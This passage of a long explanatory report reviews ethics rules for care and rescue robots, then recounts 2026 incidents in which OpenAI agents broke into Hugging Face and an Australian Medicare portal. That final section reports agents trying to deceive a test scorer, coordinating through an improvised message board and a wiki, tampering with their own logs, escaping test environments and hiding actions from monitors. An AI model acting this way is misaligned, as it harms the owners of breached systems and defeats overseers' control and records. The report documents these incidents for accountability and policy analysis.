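These totals are sums of the paper's detailed results, although its abstract gives 62 issues. More than half of the real faults were gaps in the rules. ALMI had the largest set, 39 rules, and checking it took 30 seconds on a laptop. To repair ALMI's four faults, the group added four rules and a definition, and deleted one rule. The situational conflicts would have been hard to find by reading the rules, since each arose only under a particular combination of two or three conditions out of 20 or more.

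The evidence is weakened because the people who wrote the rules and judged the faults also co-wrote the paper, though they had not developed the method. Nobody counted the faults that the tool missed, which is another weakness. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) mentions a further study with eight stakeholders, but calls it preliminary.

The ALMI figures also show how much the result depends on the purposes and concerns that people list, because the tool can test the rules only against those. The 2024 check found no over-restrictive rule in ALMI, yet Calinescu and colleagues later used R3 as their example of one. The earlier rule set may have contained a different version of R3, or nobody may have told the tool that the robot must be able to call for help for an unconscious person.

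### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate layer of software that applies SLEEC rules during operation. In its invented example, a humanoid robot at a rehabilitation centre helps patients with diabetes to follow a diet and an exercise programme. One part of the software turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising". Another part works out which action the nine rules require, and a third converts that action into tasks that replace whatever the robot had planned. Because the rules are separate from the robot's main program, staff can load a revised set without rebuilding the robot.

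In 750 tests with random combinations of conditions, the software chose the expected action every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, which is negligible compared with a four-minute deadline. The time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but realistic rule sets are small enough that this does not matter.

The perfect score does not show that the robot can recognise the conditions, because the test program supplied them directly. De Sanctis and colleagues also ran one rule on a real humanoid robot. The prototype does not yet enforce time limits, so it would not have prevented ALMI's late call. Four academics who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the rule set, but no patients or nurses did.

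The tests also could not show whether the rules mean what a nurse would take them to mean. One rule tells the robot to remind a patient at mealtimes to eat. It has three exceptions, in this order:

- If the patient is asleep, the robot gently wakes them, and alerts a nurse if this takes more than five minutes.
- If the patient is in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, the robot lets them sleep and informs a nurse.
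- If the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), the robot alerts a nurse.

The software checks each exception only if all the earlier ones hold. On this reading, the hypoglycaemia exception protects only patients in REM sleep, and a patient who is awake and at risk just gets a reminder to eat. De Sanctis and colleagues say the robot's main program should handle severe physical problems under a similar rule about exercise, and they may intend the same here. But a nurse would probably expect the warning to cover every patient. None of the 750 tests would reveal this misunderstanding, because their expected answers were based on the same reading.

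### Degrees of dress and distress

Rules like these also need yes-or-no answers to questions that are matters of degree, such as whether somebody is "undressed" or "highly distressed". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) applies fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, to the example of the nursing-home curtains.

In their example, the user assigns scores to clothes and sets 0.8 as the threshold for being dressed. A nightgown scores 0.8 and is enough by itself. A shirt (0.4) and trousers (0.5) add up to 0.9, which is also enough. A hat and one sock add up to only 0.23, so the user counts as undressed. Several pairs of socks would not help, because garments of the same kind count only once. Because the user sets the scores, the robot can accommodate different personal and cultural ideas of modesty.

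The robot estimates distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. A typical rule might be "if the person is old and all three readings are high, distress is high". Each rule receives a weight *w*, which is the degree to which its least satisfied condition holds. The robot then averages the distress levels *D* that the rules give:

D* = Σ(w × D) / Σw,

where low distress counts as 0.2, medium as 0.5 and high as 0.8. If D* is above 0.6, the robot opens the curtains even for a person who is undressed.

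Assadi and Inverardi give 0.635 as an example of high distress but leave out the arithmetic. Two weights that produce this value are 0.55 for a medium rule and 0.45 for a high one:

(0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8) / (0.55 + 0.45) = 0.635.

The readings in this case fit medium distress better than high distress, yet the robot opens the curtains. Assadi and Inverardi justify the threshold by saying that high distress dominates above 0.6, but with only these two levels, the formula puts the midpoint at 0.65. The difference is small, but it shows that somebody still has to choose the threshold. Fuzzy logic usefully makes that choice visible and adjustable, but it does not show that a fast pulse means distress rather than fever or a recent walk. Nobody has tried the method with real users.

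### Misheard answers and changed minds

ALMI's rules depend just as heavily on perception. If the robot misses the fall, R3′ never applies. If it mistakes a voice on the television for a reply, it treats an unconscious person as someone who has refused help, and no longer has to call. If it treats a conscious person who cannot hear the question as unresponsive, it makes an unwanted call. This last mistake is usually much less harmful, so when in doubt the robot should probably assume that the user is unresponsive. However, after too many false alarms, the people who answer the calls may take them less seriously.

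People may also disagree about what a correctly heard answer means. ALMI is for users with mild cognitive impairments, and a user might refuse help without understanding that their hip is broken. A family member might want the robot to call for help anyway, while a lawyer might point out that an impairment does not by itself remove the right to refuse. A logic checker can show that two rules clash, but not whether autonomy or safety should take priority. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that the people involved may never agree, and call for better methods of negotiation.

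No list of rules covers every situation. "HumanOnFloor" could describe a visitor with a sprained ankle or a user doing stretches, and R3′ does not specify whose assent counts. R2 depends on a working phone. The rule language has an "otherwise" clause for fallbacks, so the group could require a loud alarm if the call fails, but only if someone anticipates the failure. Cruise's rule for pulling over after a collision likewise had no exception for a person underneath the car.

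A user's wishes may change while the robot is doing a task. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) studied a set of body sensors that monitors a patient's health and lets the patient switch from full to partial monitoring at any time. Using LEGOS-SLEEC, they found that if the patient switched while the system was tracking vital signs outdoors, one rule would require it to stop and another would require it to carry on, leaving it stuck.

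Silva Junior and colleagues propose separating fixed requirements, such as safety and certification, from values such as privacy and autonomy, which people may balance according to the situation. If the system cannot resolve a conflict, a person decides and records the reason. The distinction helps, but it puts safety ahead of autonomy, so a user who refuses an ambulance starts at a disadvantage.

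Each change to the rules can also introduce a new conflict. Checking ALMI's 39 rules took half a minute, so repeating the check before loading any revision would be practical. Finding the right people to resolve any conflicts would take far longer. Until they did, the robot could keep using the old rules, except where the change withdraws the user's consent.

### Which duties in the EU AI Act apply

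Calinescu and colleagues describe the AI Act and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as mandatory for ALMI because the robot is meant for use in the EU. The GDPR already applies to the images and health information that a care robot collects. The AI Act takes effect in stages, and the EU has amended it to postpone the part with the most demanding requirements for such a robot. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The earlier dates in the table come from the Act itself.

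| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Not to exploit a person's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
| To make clear that people are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the sensitive uses that the Act lists | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

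The high-risk duties include managing risks, keeping records and making sure people can oversee the system. Whether these duties would apply to ALMI depends on what a company sold it for. A robot sold as a medical device that needs independent approval would probably fall under the 2028 date, while one that only helped with cooking might not count as high-risk. While ALMI remains a research prototype, most of the Act does not apply to it.

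The SLEEC method could give a manufacturer some of the evidence it will need, such as a record of the risks it considered and why it chose each exception. But the Act does not specify how long a robot should respect a refusal. It requires manufacturers of high-risk systems to manage risks to both health and fundamental rights, and a call that protects a user's health may go against that user's wishes.

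## Software support for the people who care for an older adult

A home-care robot can call for help after a fall, but somebody has to answer. That person is often a relative or neighbour, and the arrangement can fail for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as a neighbour being on holiday. Some researchers have therefore tried to make the group of helpers more resilient, with software in a supporting role.

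### Circles of support

A *circle of support* is the group of people an older adult relies on at home. *Socio-Technical Resilience for Community Healthcare* (Bennaceur, Stuart and colleagues, 2023) includes relatives, neighbours, volunteers, social workers, paid carers and medical professionals. The term is narrower in work with people who have learning disabilities. Thera's *Creating a lasting circle of support* describes a circle of usually six or more people, none of them paid. The wider meaning suits frail older adults better, because a missed visit from a nurse can matter as much as one from a relative.

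*The Safety Net of Aging in Place*, based on interviews with ten retirees who lived independently, distinguishes circles of helpers whose membership is predetermined, chosen, or based on shared interests, location or identity. Most older adults and their families coordinate these helpers by hand, as the need arises.

Bennaceur and colleagues propose a framework called SERVICE (Socio-Technical Resilience for the Vulnerable), in which software helps people to represent, reason about and coordinate the circle of people who care for an older adult. It is meant to help the circle cope when the older adult's needs or circumstances change. Funding came from the British resilience programme that Calinescu led and from a project on people made vulnerable by COVID-19.

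### A daughter falls ill

An invented example shows what the software might do. A widower comes home on Monday after a hip operation, and his daughter gets flu on Tuesday morning.

| Task | Usual helper | While the daughter is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Washing and dressing, every morning | Paid carer, 7 hours a week | Paid carer |
| Evening meal and tablets, every day | Daughter, 7 hours a week | Neighbour brings the meal; paid carer returns for the tablets |
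| Shopping, Wednesday | Daughter, 2 hours | Neighbour |
| Drive to the hospital, Thursday | Daughter, 3 hours | Volunteer driver |
| Keeping a spare key | Daughter | Neighbour |

The software *represents* the circle by storing these tasks along with what each person can and will do. It records, for example, that the neighbour does not drive, that the volunteer drivers need two days' notice, and that the father does not want the neighbour to help him wash.

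To *reason* about it, the software marks the daughter as unavailable and finds that four of the five tasks now have no helper. The hospital trip is on Thursday, but the request to the drivers must go out today. The key is easy to overlook because nobody needs it until the carer arrives and has to get in. On Monday, when there was still time to arrange a backup, the software could have shown that four tasks depended on one person.

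The software *coordinates* the change by sending requests and tracking the answers. If no driver has accepted by mid-afternoon, it alerts a social worker. Each task needs one named person who has agreed to do it. Otherwise, the neighbour and the carer may each assume the other has given the tablets. The father also has to agree, especially to giving the neighbour a key. When his daughter recovers, the family might keep part of the new arrangement, such as the neighbour's meals on two evenings a week.

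### Trying out a map of one's contacts

As an early result, Bennaceur and colleagues report that older adults appreciated being able to represent and reflect on their circle. Researchers in the same COVID-19 project had a similar response to an app meant to reduce loneliness. Stuart, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Intervention in Loneliness in Older Adults*, describe three rounds of research, all by video call:

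- In late 2020, 33 people in 11 focus groups watched a video about a fictional woman who used the app to keep track of her loneliness, contacts and activities.
- In January 2021, ten people discussed sketches of the app's screens in interviews.
- In July 2021, 12 people aged 62 to 87 tried a working prototype for a week and then gave interviews.

Users of the prototype placed the people they knew in the inner, middle or outer ring of a map. They usually put family and close friends in the inner ring, and clubs, neighbours and carers further out. Many participants found the map reassuring. An 87-year-old man thought it drew attention to acquaintances whom people might take for granted. Others saw no need for it, and several feared that a nearly empty map would make a lonely person feel worse. Stuart and colleagues concluded that offering such a map without follow-up help would be irresponsible.

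Participants were much less willing to share their moods through the app, partly because they did not want to burden anyone. They wanted to give help as well as receive it. One woman's inner ring included both the father she supported and the friend who supported her. A map of only the widower's helpers would leave out what he does for them.

These studies provide very little evidence about resilience. They had no comparison group and did not test what happened when a helper dropped out. The prototype could not yet suggest activities. Everyone in the first and last rounds was White British, and few participants said they were lonely. Harkin, Stevenson and colleagues later reported an intervention study, also on loneliness, in *Older adults can re-appraise loneliness using a social connectivity app* (2025). To test SERVICE, researchers would need to compare circles with and without the software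 and count the visits that nobody made.

### Why survivors help one another

The members of a circle mostly know one another, but in a fire or an earthquake the nearest help may come from strangers. Several of the SERVICE researchers have also studied how a robot could find that help. *The IDEA of Us* (Gavidia-Calderon, Kordoni and colleagues, 2024) draws on the *social identity approach*, a theory from social psychology. According to this theory, people have both a personal identity and identities from the groups they belong to, and they tend to treat members of their own group more favourably. The situation determines which identity guides their behaviour. For example, a software engineer caught in a flood acts towards the neighbours as a fellow survivor.

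Shared danger can turn a crowd of strangers into such a group. Research on emergencies has found that most survivors help others get out, often before first responders arrive. Psychologists call these helpers *zero responders*. A minority put their own safety first. Zero responders take a much greater risk than a passer-by who frees a delivery robot from the snow.

### A robot that decides whom to ask

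IDEA is a software architecture that Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues illustrate with a small rescue robot. The robot can find an injured person but cannot carry one. It has to call the first responders, who may be busy, or ask a nearby survivor, who may refuse. It decides in four steps:

1. It collects *identity markers*, such as whether the survivor says "we" or "I".
2. A trained classifier uses the markers to estimate the probability that the survivor identifies with the other survivors.
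3. The software builds a game, in the mathematical sense, from the robot's options, the survivor's possible responses and the value of each outcome to both.
4. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own, and the robot carries out its part.

In one version of the game, a survivor who gets out safely scores 1, plus 0.3 for acting in line with their identity or minus 0.3 for acting against it. Someone who identifies with the group therefore scores 1.3 for helping the injured person and 0.7 for leaving them behind. These scores are reversed for someone who does not identify with the group, so the prediction depends heavily on the probability from step 2.

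A simpler invented example shows how the robot could use that probability. A first responder would take 6 minutes to reach the injured person. A willing survivor would take 3, but a refusal would waste a minute before the robot called a first responder, making 7 in all. If the survivor agrees with probability *p*, the average wait after asking is

3p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 4p minutes.

This is less than 6 minutes whenever *p* is above one in four.

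Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues tested IDEA in a simulation where 800 people leave a transport hub through two exits, with eight first responders to help. They measured the emergency's severity by the time a fallen person needs to recover without help. They tried 20 recovery times, from 30 seconds to 10 minutes, and ran 100 evacuations for each in four set-ups. The table gives the median evacuation time in seconds for five of these recovery times.

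| Recovery time without help | No robot | Robot always calls first responders | Robot always asks survivors | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 309 | 268.5 | 292.5 | 265 |
| 180 | 310 | 262 | 282 | 268 |
| 360 | 308 | 314 | 297.5 | 266 |
| 450 | 320 | 284 | 286.5 | 312 |
| 600 | 310 | 292.5 | 298.5 | 272 |

The paper's headline figure, a 13.6 per cent reduction in evacuation time, comes from the 360-second setting. Across all 20 settings, the reduction ranges from about 1 to 15 per cent. IDEA had the lowest or joint-lowest median in 13 of them.

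Part of this gain comes from the simulation's assumption that a survivor's help shortens recovery by 2 per cent per time step, but by 22 per cent if the robot asked for it, because the robot might bring oxygen or other equipment. The measure of severity is also doubtful, since without a robot the evacuation took about as long when recovery lasted 10 minutes as when it lasted 30 seconds.

The evidence that identity helped is weaker still. The simulated people do not speak, so the classifier used their age, gender and cultural background. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for help, 0 for none), was 0.25, the same as predicting 50 per cent every time. Unlike the robots that always called or always asked, IDEA also took account of distances and whether a first responder was free. Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues attribute IDEA's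 advantage to its identity-aware models, but a robot that used only distance and availability might have done as well. Their earlier classifier, which used speech, scored better, at 0.12, but on expressions from videos of survivors' accounts, not on what people say to a robot.

### Adding a deadline

A short average wait can still include dangerously long ones. If the survivor in the invented example agrees with probability 0.8, asking gives an average wait of 3.8 minutes, but one time in five the injured person waits 7 minutes. If the rescue service requires help to arrive within 6.5 minutes at least 90 per cent of the time, asking fails that requirement, and the robot should call the first responder even though the average wait is longer.

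Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues (2026), in *FormIDEAble*, add requirements of this kind to IDEA. Their software looks for the strategy that

minimises E[cost], subject to P(goal reached with cost ≤ B) ≥ q.

Here the cost might be time or the use of first responders, and the goal might be to get help to the injured person. *B* is the limit on the cost, and *q* is the required probability. To find the strategy, the software builds a model in which the robot chooses some steps, others happen by chance, and time and costs add up.

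The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the robot estimates a 95 per cent chance that a survivor will agree, asking appears to meet the 90 per cent requirement, but if the real chance is 60 per cent, help arrives in time in only 60 per cent of cases. Lestingi and colleagues leave the effect of such errors to future work.

FormIDEAble was tested in 4,000 simulations in the IDEA simulator. With 800 evacuees and nine first responders, it was slightly faster than IDEA and called first responders less often. It was about as fast as a robot that always called them. When the numbers of evacuees and first responders varied more widely, FormIDEAble's advantage over IDEA was negligible. At least 93 per cent of its predictions that help would arrive in time were correct, but its classifier was trained on the same simulator, so this does not show that it could predict how real people behave.

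In a separate test, a single survivor could help only one of two injured people, one of them a child. A strategy that only minimised time did not consistently improve the child's chances. Requiring the robot to put the child first improved those chances substantially and lengthened the task only a little. Somebody therefore has to set such priorities beforehand, as with the care robot's rules.

Lestingi and colleagues suggest that FormIDEAble could also help circles of support, but they have not tested this. People still have to build the model and write the safety requirements by hand for each new use.

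### Private records and unpaid work

The widower's records would show when he is alone, who has a key and perhaps which relative no longer visits. They would also include details about his helpers, such as his daughter's illness. A thief or one side in a family quarrel could use some of this.

The best protection is probably to show each person only what they need for their task. The neighbour needs to know that the father would like a meal at six. The software needs a record that the daughter is unavailable, but not the reason. The father should decide who can see all the information. Too much secrecy can also cause problems, since a carer who cannot find out who has the key may have to get the door broken down.

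Better coordination could also shift work onto relatives. If the software can quickly find someone willing to step in, a council may see less reason to pay for care. The daughter in the example already provides 12 of the 19 hours of help. If the neighbour also agrees to every request, the timetable will look full, and people may not notice that both of them are exhausted. The father might then hide what he needs to avoid burdening them.

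But the same records could also help the daughter show that she needs a break and ask for more paid care. When a gap appears, the software could offer the work to paid services before asking a relative who has already covered several gaps that month, and let the relative refuse without giving a reason. A trial should record each helper's hours as well as missed visits, so that its results include extra work of the kind the hospital porters did.

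### Guessing who will help

IDEA's simulated classifier used the age, gender and cultural background of both the survivor and the injured person. A robot that worked this way might not ask a man to help a woman from another culture, so she could wait longer for help because of her gender and culture. Using these traits also fits badly with the theory behind IDEA, in which shared danger overrides such differences.

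Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues cite evidence that these characteristics affect who helps whom, and they plan to combine several kinds of marker. But even an accurate average can be wrong about a particular person. Retraining the classifier on new data, as FormIDEAble does, may not correct the error, because people the robot never asks have no chance to show that its prediction about them was wrong.

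The robot could avoid most of this by asking the nearest able survivor. In the invented example, asking is worthwhile on average if the chance of agreement is more than one in four, and the research on emergencies suggests most survivors are willing. If a refusal would cause a dangerous delay, the robot could call a first responder at the same time, although that uses up scarce help. In a circle of support there is even less reason to guess, because the neighbour can say beforehand whether she would come at three in the morning.

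## OpenAI's agents in other organisations' systems

A software agent can enter another organisation's computers without its makers noticing. Agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did this twice in the summer of 2026. In June, one of them obtained non-public files from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was training and testing the agents internally and had not intended either intrusion. It discovered the Medicare intrusion nearly two months later, when the agent was no longer running but most of the recovery work had yet to begin.

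### The customer who turned out to be the source

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July. On 19 July, an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. The next day, its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials they had found, and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI realised only then, about a week after the attack had peaked, that its own agents were the attackers. It took responsibility publicly on 21 July.

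OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but decided that the test could continue. Another team had already seen an agent use the board in late May. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling an incident on 5 July did not know that the board existed.

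OpenAI published a report on 26 August, alongside one by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents could already produce answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Many journalists had assumed that the agents were trying to get the answers.

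If the agents were trying to fool the scorer, locking the answers away would not help. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for reaching a goal by unintended means, which can strengthen the habit, so it had to correct its training as well as its security. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the intrusion as much a failure of alignment (making agents do what their makers intend) as of security.

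OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their independent report covers neither the missed warnings nor the company's response. Readers depend largely on OpenAI's own account for those, and Forlini notes that this account omits the instructions the researchers gave the agents. Still, METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, far more than an outsider would normally see.

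### Ninety-seven days at the Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the records of its earlier training and test runs for similar behaviour. It found that an agent researching public spending on medicine had gained access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June (19 June local time). The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

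Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages presented to the Australian parliament on 23 November. The table breaks down the period from the intrusion to the public announcement.

| Period in 2026, Australian time | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody acts on the intrusion; OpenAI has documented it by the end of this period |
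| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI checks its findings, then emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | Services Australia finds the email, confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | The government prepares to announce the breach |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company said it had spent the time after discovery "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that this had been a mistake. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he said "Our response here was not good enough" and added that it was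 better to inform people even with partial information.

There is a case for checking first, because a company reviewing billions of runs will find many suspicious traces that lead nowhere, and each false alarm wastes the recipient's time. According to the Australian records, Services Australia began testing OpenAI's claim on a Monday and had confirmed the weakness by Tuesday. A false alarm would therefore have wasted about two days of its experts' time, whereas OpenAI's checks left the portal open for another month to anyone else who found the same weakness.

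OpenAI also sent its warning to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours. This was a poor way to tell a government that a company's agent had entered its systems, though the address was a reasonable place to report a software weakness, since the right technical team did eventually read the email. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice.

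The government was slow too. Services Australia rated the incident "low impact", and a briefing for ministers on 18 September said it had no regulatory implications. The country's AI Safety Institute only heard about it the next day, after a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had told it. Services Australia's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both agreed. The rating was defensible given the data involved, but it did not reflect how people would react to an AI agent entering a government system, or to a company that, like Cruise, had not promptly disclosed what it knew.

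### What had to happen after the agents stopped

OpenAI first had to find out what the agents had accessed. At Hugging Face, they had run their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also reached an account at another service and a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company. OpenAI then widened its search to activity since November 2025. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was using its AI models to help review about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Few victims could afford such a search. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion if OpenAI had not written to it.

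Early accounts of the extent of the damage were unreliable. When the Australian government announced the breach, Marles said that the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, some of it not public.

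OpenAI also had to tell the people affected, and by October it had contacted more than 100 organisations. Four outside researchers discovered one case, in which its agents had used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports the researchers' count of 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages, which they attributed to 3,103 agents. The volunteers or staff who run such a site then have to decide which edits to remove, much as the firefighters in San Francisco had to move other people's cars.

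Wiping and rebuilding a compromised server is a quick way to close the security hole, but it may destroy the record of what the intruder did. METR and Redwood found that the agents had also tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions, so investigators needed records that the agents could not access. Hugging Face used its own evidence to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, and Services Australia checked its logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. In the United States, several state attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep its internal documents.

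Services Australia took the Medicare portal offline on 15 September, which protected the data but deprived researchers of the statistics they got from it. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, asked for the data to move to the government's newer and better-protected platform, although repairing the weakness would have been enough to restore the service. This is closer to what Amir and Kant call transformability than to a return to normal, and it deals with a problem that existed before OpenAI's agent accessed the portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government also wanted to know why its own systems had not detected the access.

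### Anthropic's search of its own tests

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs after the Hugging Face attack. It found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, and disclosed the incidents on 30 July. Both companies had told the European Commission about their incidents before announcing them, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic told the Australian committee that it knew of no such case involving Australian government websites.

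Anthropic's disclosure seems to have gone better than OpenAI's in Australia, but its detection was not obviously better, since Anthropic also found the intrusions only by looking back. The numbers of incidents are hard to compare because OpenAI searched billions of training and test runs, and a company that searches more will usually find more. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced that the company had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic, like OpenAI, decided for itself what to pause.

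Google handled a similar case less openly. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### Duties to report that may not apply

No American federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken into someone else's system. The closest duties are in state and European law, and most of them depend on how much harm the incident causes.

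| Law | Deadline | Position in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No known breakout has clearly met its definition of a critical safety incident |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | They take effect at the start of 2027, with nearly the same definition |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | OpenAI reported, but lawyers dispute whether it had to |
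| Australian law | None yet | The companies decide whether to disclose |

The European dispute is about whether the Hugging Face attack counts as a *serious incident*, which the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report. Serious incidents include deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta observe that the attack arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

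The other part concerns timing, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Some lawyers therefore think it does not cover these intrusions at all. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, replied that the exemption ends if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. That seems sensible, since tests are exempt because their effects stay contained, but the Commission will still have to persuade a court if a company objects.

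The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it considered their voluntary accounts insufficient. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office can fine a company for a misleading answer and can then evaluate the model itself. As of October, the Office had found no breach of the AI Act. Its enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August, after the attack.

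Even a disputed duty to notify may have led OpenAI to report faster. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on 20 July and told the Commission before its public statement on 21 July, but it took 29 days to notify Australia, where no such duty existed. However, the Hugging Face attack was more serious and already public, so OpenAI had other reasons to hurry.

A rapid review by Australian government agencies produced 18 recommendations, which the government accepted in full on 10 November. One asks the government to consider mandatory reporting, within a set time, of AI safety incidents "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no duty to report and sets no starting date. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)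 reports that the government did not release the review's findings. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how frankly Services Australia, which helped conduct the review, assessed its own part.

The proposed wording would be better than a definition based on harm, because a company that has just found an intrusion often does not know how much harm it caused. In June, nobody was hurt. A duty triggered by unauthorised access would have covered the Medicare case from the day OpenAI confirmed it. It would also produce many reports of trivial events, so the first report would have to be short. The government expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, which should make them less inclined to wait for their lawyers before reporting.

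Nobody has established whether OpenAI broke Australian law. Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about this. HeadTopics says the agent's access broke no current law, but it also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation therefore does not clear the company. Existing computer crime laws fit such cases badly. The main American law requires proof that somebody intentionally gained unauthorised access, and OpenAI says it did not intend what its agents did. Australia is considering an offence of failing to prevent such conduct, which could make a company liable without proof that anyone there intended it.

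The American investigations have not settled the matter either. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. In September, Axios reported inquiries by a senator (*OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*) and by the Federal Trade Commission (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*). These are demands for evidence rather than findings. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still concluded that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack others.

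### Two pauses and two restarts

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice after the Hugging Face attack. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

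The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments, and they found several ways out that the company had not known about. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, restricted internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It then resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October and announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

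OpenAI's stated reason for restarting training was carefully limited. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes it as having found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. An agent might still find a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect only after the agent had reached another organisation's server. The risk may be acceptable, but the organisations that own those servers had no part in the decision to accept it.

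The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood reported that a trial review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. So at the time of the restart, the public evidence that the monitoring worked came mainly from OpenAI itself.

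### Who should approve a restart

The main arguments for letting a company set its own conditions are knowledge and speed. OpenAI's engineers know their systems far better than any official, and in September they found and repaired weaknesses within 11 days. An outside body would need access to some of the company's most sensitive secrets and might take months to develop the expertise. OpenAI stopped voluntarily twice, to its own disadvantage, and companies might become less willing to pause over a small incident if they needed outside permission to restart.

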